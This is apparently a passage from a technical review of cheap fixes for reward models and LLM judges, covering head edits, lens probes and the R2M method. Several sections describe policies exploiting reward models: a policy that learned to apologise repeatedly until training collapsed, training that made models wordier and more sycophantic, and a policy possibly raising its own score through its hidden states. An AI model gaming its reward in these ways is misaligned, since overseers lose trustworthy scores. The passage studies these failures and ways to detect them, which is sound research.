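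In best-of-N selection with 16, 64 or 256 candidates, the edited head picked responses 10–17% shorter than those the original head picked. The share that the grader flagged as too long fell by 6 to 15 percentage points. Quality rose in all six comparisons, but by no more than 0.06 points with 64 or 256 candidates. The edited head, which gained 36 points on the benchmark, therefore selected shorter responses of about the same quality.

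The team then used the reward model to train both language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the results on 100 new prompts after 80 rounds of training.

| Model | Reward | Quality | Too long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
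| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original head | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited head | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original head | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited head | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original head made both Qwen and Llama wordier and somewhat more sycophantic, and using the edited head prevented most or all of this. The edited head also led to higher-quality responses from Qwen and about the same quality from Llama. These are the best results so far for a head edit in actual training, but they cover only one reward model, and the sycophancy figures are based on a handful of responses. The grader also counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's view was wrong or unsupported, so a model that had learned to contradict users who were right would still score well.

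### Preferences labelled by a probe

Evaluators also label training data for other models. Mukherjee and Sitaram took three sets of labels for the same pools of response pairs, one from a judge's verdicts, one from a lens probe on that judge, and one from humans. They trained small language models on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pairs with human labels.

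| Benchmark | Judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | Qwen, 7B | 1.5B | 46.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | Qwen, 7B | 3B | 62.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen, 7B | 1.5B | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma, 9B | 1.5B | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen, 7B | 3B | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.3 |

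In the first row, the probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. For the larger trained model, they closed 63%. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 1 to 3 points, and a second run of the setup in the last row found no difference. In that setup, the gain reached 2.9 points with smaller pools of 256 or 512 pairs.

Length could explain most of these results. Judging by length alone scores 80% and 96% on these benchmarks, close to the models trained on human labels, so these models may have learned little from even the best labels except a rule about length. The LLMBar test has only 80 pairs, so its scores have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The experiment measured whether the models rank pairs correctly, not whether they write better answers.

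A probe is useful when only a few hundred pairs in a much larger pool have human labels. If every pair has a human label, developers can train on the labels directly.

### Benchmark rank and selection among real candidates

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that a better benchmark score need not mean better selection. The team fitted linear heads to a middle layer of frozen vision-language models. They used human labels only to choose the layer, not to train the heads. Most training pairs consisted of a web caption and a copy with an error inserted by a program, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one.

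The head on a 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses about images, and took about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning. But the same model, prompted to act as a judge, beat the head by 4.7 points on the one benchmark where the team compared them.

To see what the benchmark score left out, Li and colleagues split the planted errors by whether CLIP could detect the change and trained one head on each set. The two heads did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The team also had heads choose among 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts, which included captions, mathematics problems with figures and exam questions. A head's rank on the benchmark did not predict its rank at this task. Where a head beat a majority vote among the candidates, by 7 to 11 points,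 a judge based on the probability the model assigned to each answer did just as well without any training.

Prompted judges may be different. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated at above 0.9 with their best-of-N accuracy on exam questions.

The training objective suggests why the heads behaved this way. If the head could compute any function, most of the loss would push it towards the score

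s(x, y) = (1/β) · log[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + C

where p(y|x) is the probability of response y to input x among the original captions, q(y|x) is its probability among the altered ones, and β and C are constants. A linear head can only approximate this. The score measures how unlike a planted error a response is, and it has no term for how wrong the response is. A model that describes a dog where there is none has made a different kind of mistake from a swapped colour word, so a head may catch one and miss the other. The same concern applies to reward models repaired with artificially rewritten responses.

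Li and colleagues therefore collected real mistakes by having the generating model produce candidates and labeling them with inexpensive automatic checks. They then retrained the head on the resulting pairs. When the new head chose the captions, hallucination fell by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. In image generation, the share of images that passed the checks rose by 5.4 points. The new head still scored lower than the old one on every reward benchmark, so an engineer choosing by benchmark score would have discarded the more useful head.

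### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

As the model being trained, called the policy, learns, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Optimising a policy against a fixed readout can also make the readout less reliable, because the policy learns to produce whatever raises the score, including responses that exploit the readout's errors. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and training collapsed.

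Their method, R2M, keeps the reward model's backbone frozen but updates a small part of the reward model after each training step:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and R2M stores the hidden states from the policy's last layer.
2. The reward model's backbone computes its usual vector H for each response. An added attention block uses H to extract relevant information from the policy's hidden states, which gives a second vector Ĥ.
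3. The head scores the mixture (1 − ω)Ĥ + ωH. The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7.
4. The policy trains on these scores in the ordinary way.
5. For each prompt, R2M treats the responses with the highest and lowest scores as a preference pair. It updates the attention block and the head with the Bradley-Terry loss and a term that spreads the scores apart.

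R2M therefore trains an attention block as well as a head. If both models' hidden states have 4,096 entries, the attention block has about 34 million weights, compared with 4,097 in the head and 8 billion in the whole reward model. The policy computes its hidden states anyway, and Huang, Xia and colleagues report that R2M adds little time or memory to training, much less than updating the full reward model would.

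The table compares win rates in per cent, all with GRPO. The dialogue figures adjust for length.

| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 22.7 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| Trained further beforehand, then fixed | 22.9 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Only the head updated | 23.5 | 32.0 | 67.0 |
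| R2M | 25.8 | 35.6 | 81.0 |

Updating only the head takes the least compute of the fixes in the table, but the results are poor. It added 0.8 and 2.5 points on dialogue and lost 8.2 on summaries. Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute the small gains to the labels, because the reward model's own scores decided which response in each pair counted as better. If the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the label repeats the mistake. But the labels can't fully explain the loss on summaries, since further training on preference data beforehand lowered that result just as much.

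R2M also makes its own labels, but it recomputes the scores with the policy's hidden states included. In a test with a similar training algorithm, Llama's win rate was 34.5% with R2M, 28.4% with a fixed reward model, and 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, which indicates that these states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 77–79% without new human labels. The experiments do not show whether, over longer training, a policy would learn to raise its own score by changing its hidden states.

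### Moving a probe to another judge or domain

If a probe worked on judges and data it had never been fitted to, one set of labels could repair many evaluators. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by fitting a lens probe to 49 judges and applying it to the 50th. On adversarial LLMBar, the probe matched human judgments 7.7 points more often than the new judge's own verdicts did, roughly a quarter of the gain from a probe fitted to that judge. It improved on the verdicts of 78% of judges. The transferred probe lost 0.7 points on JudgeBench and 3.1 on RewardBench 2.

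Adding response length to the transferred probe raised the gain to 32 points on LLMBar and 27 on RewardBench 2. The researchers rightly set these figures aside, because length alone is almost enough to identify the correct answers on both benchmarks. Transferring a probe to a new judge also saves little work for anyone who has the human labels. The labels apply to the response pairs whichever judge is used, so they can be reused to fit a new probe with little effort.

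Applying a probe to different data is harder. When Mukherjee and Sitaram held out each of eight benchmarks in turn, the probe beat the judge's verdict on only one. A probe fitted to several pooled datasets did better, gaining 3 points on a dataset it had not been fitted to, perhaps because pooling makes it harder for a probe to rely on a rule that holds on only some benchmarks.

Maiya and colleagues' probes were more robust to a change of data, and their label-free directions varied much less between datasets than those fitted to labels. A label-free probe may therefore be safer for unfamiliar data, even though probes fitted to labels do better on their own training data.

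Directions for surface features may transfer to new data better than directions for quality. Fein and colleagues' uncertainty edit had the intended effect on RewardBench 2, which they had not used to find the direction. In the 257 cases they examined where the edit changed a reward model's preferred response, GPT-5.1 rated the expressed uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

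A probe can also change which judge is best. When Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked their 50 judges by probe accuracy instead of verdict accuracy, a different judge came first on seven of eight benchmarks. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.55 and was only 0.20 on adversarial LLMBar. An engineer who plans to add a probe should therefore compare candidate judges with their probes in place.

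### What a cheap fix requires

Fitting a probe requires access to the evaluator's activations, and editing a head requires access to its weights. Developers have both for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models. A customer or outside auditor who uses a commercial judge usually receives only text, and sometimes token probabilities. They can still correct the judge's output, but they can't use information that is present only in its activations.

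The labels must come from the kind of data the evaluator will judge and include enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. During training, that data changes as the policy changes, so labels collected at the start can go out of date. The multimodal study suggests drawing new pairs from the policy's current responses.

The responses in each pair must also differ mainly in the quality the head is meant to judge. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a head learned to prefer human captions to the model's own captions for the same images. The human captions also differed in length and style, and the head evidently learned those differences. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would give 50%, and it picked the caption with more hallucination in every best-of-N comparison.

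The labels must come from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's flaw, or the new head will learn it too. Suitable labels can come from experts with time to check the facts, or from programs that test code or compare an answer with a known solution.

A probe adds little when a program can easily check every answer, because the program can select responses and reward the policy directly. For the same reason, probes are of limited use for catching a policy that exploits its reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues sorted responses by hand and found that the hidden states of exploitative responses were more like each other (average similarity 0.67) than like those of normal responses (0.45). A probe could probably separate the two groups, but so could a simple text search if the exploit is a string of apologies. Probes are most valuable where reliable checks exist but are impractical to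 run on every response. An overseer can then check a sample, fit a head to the results and apply it to the rest. When nobody can reliably tell which answer is better, there are no trustworthy labels to fit a head to.
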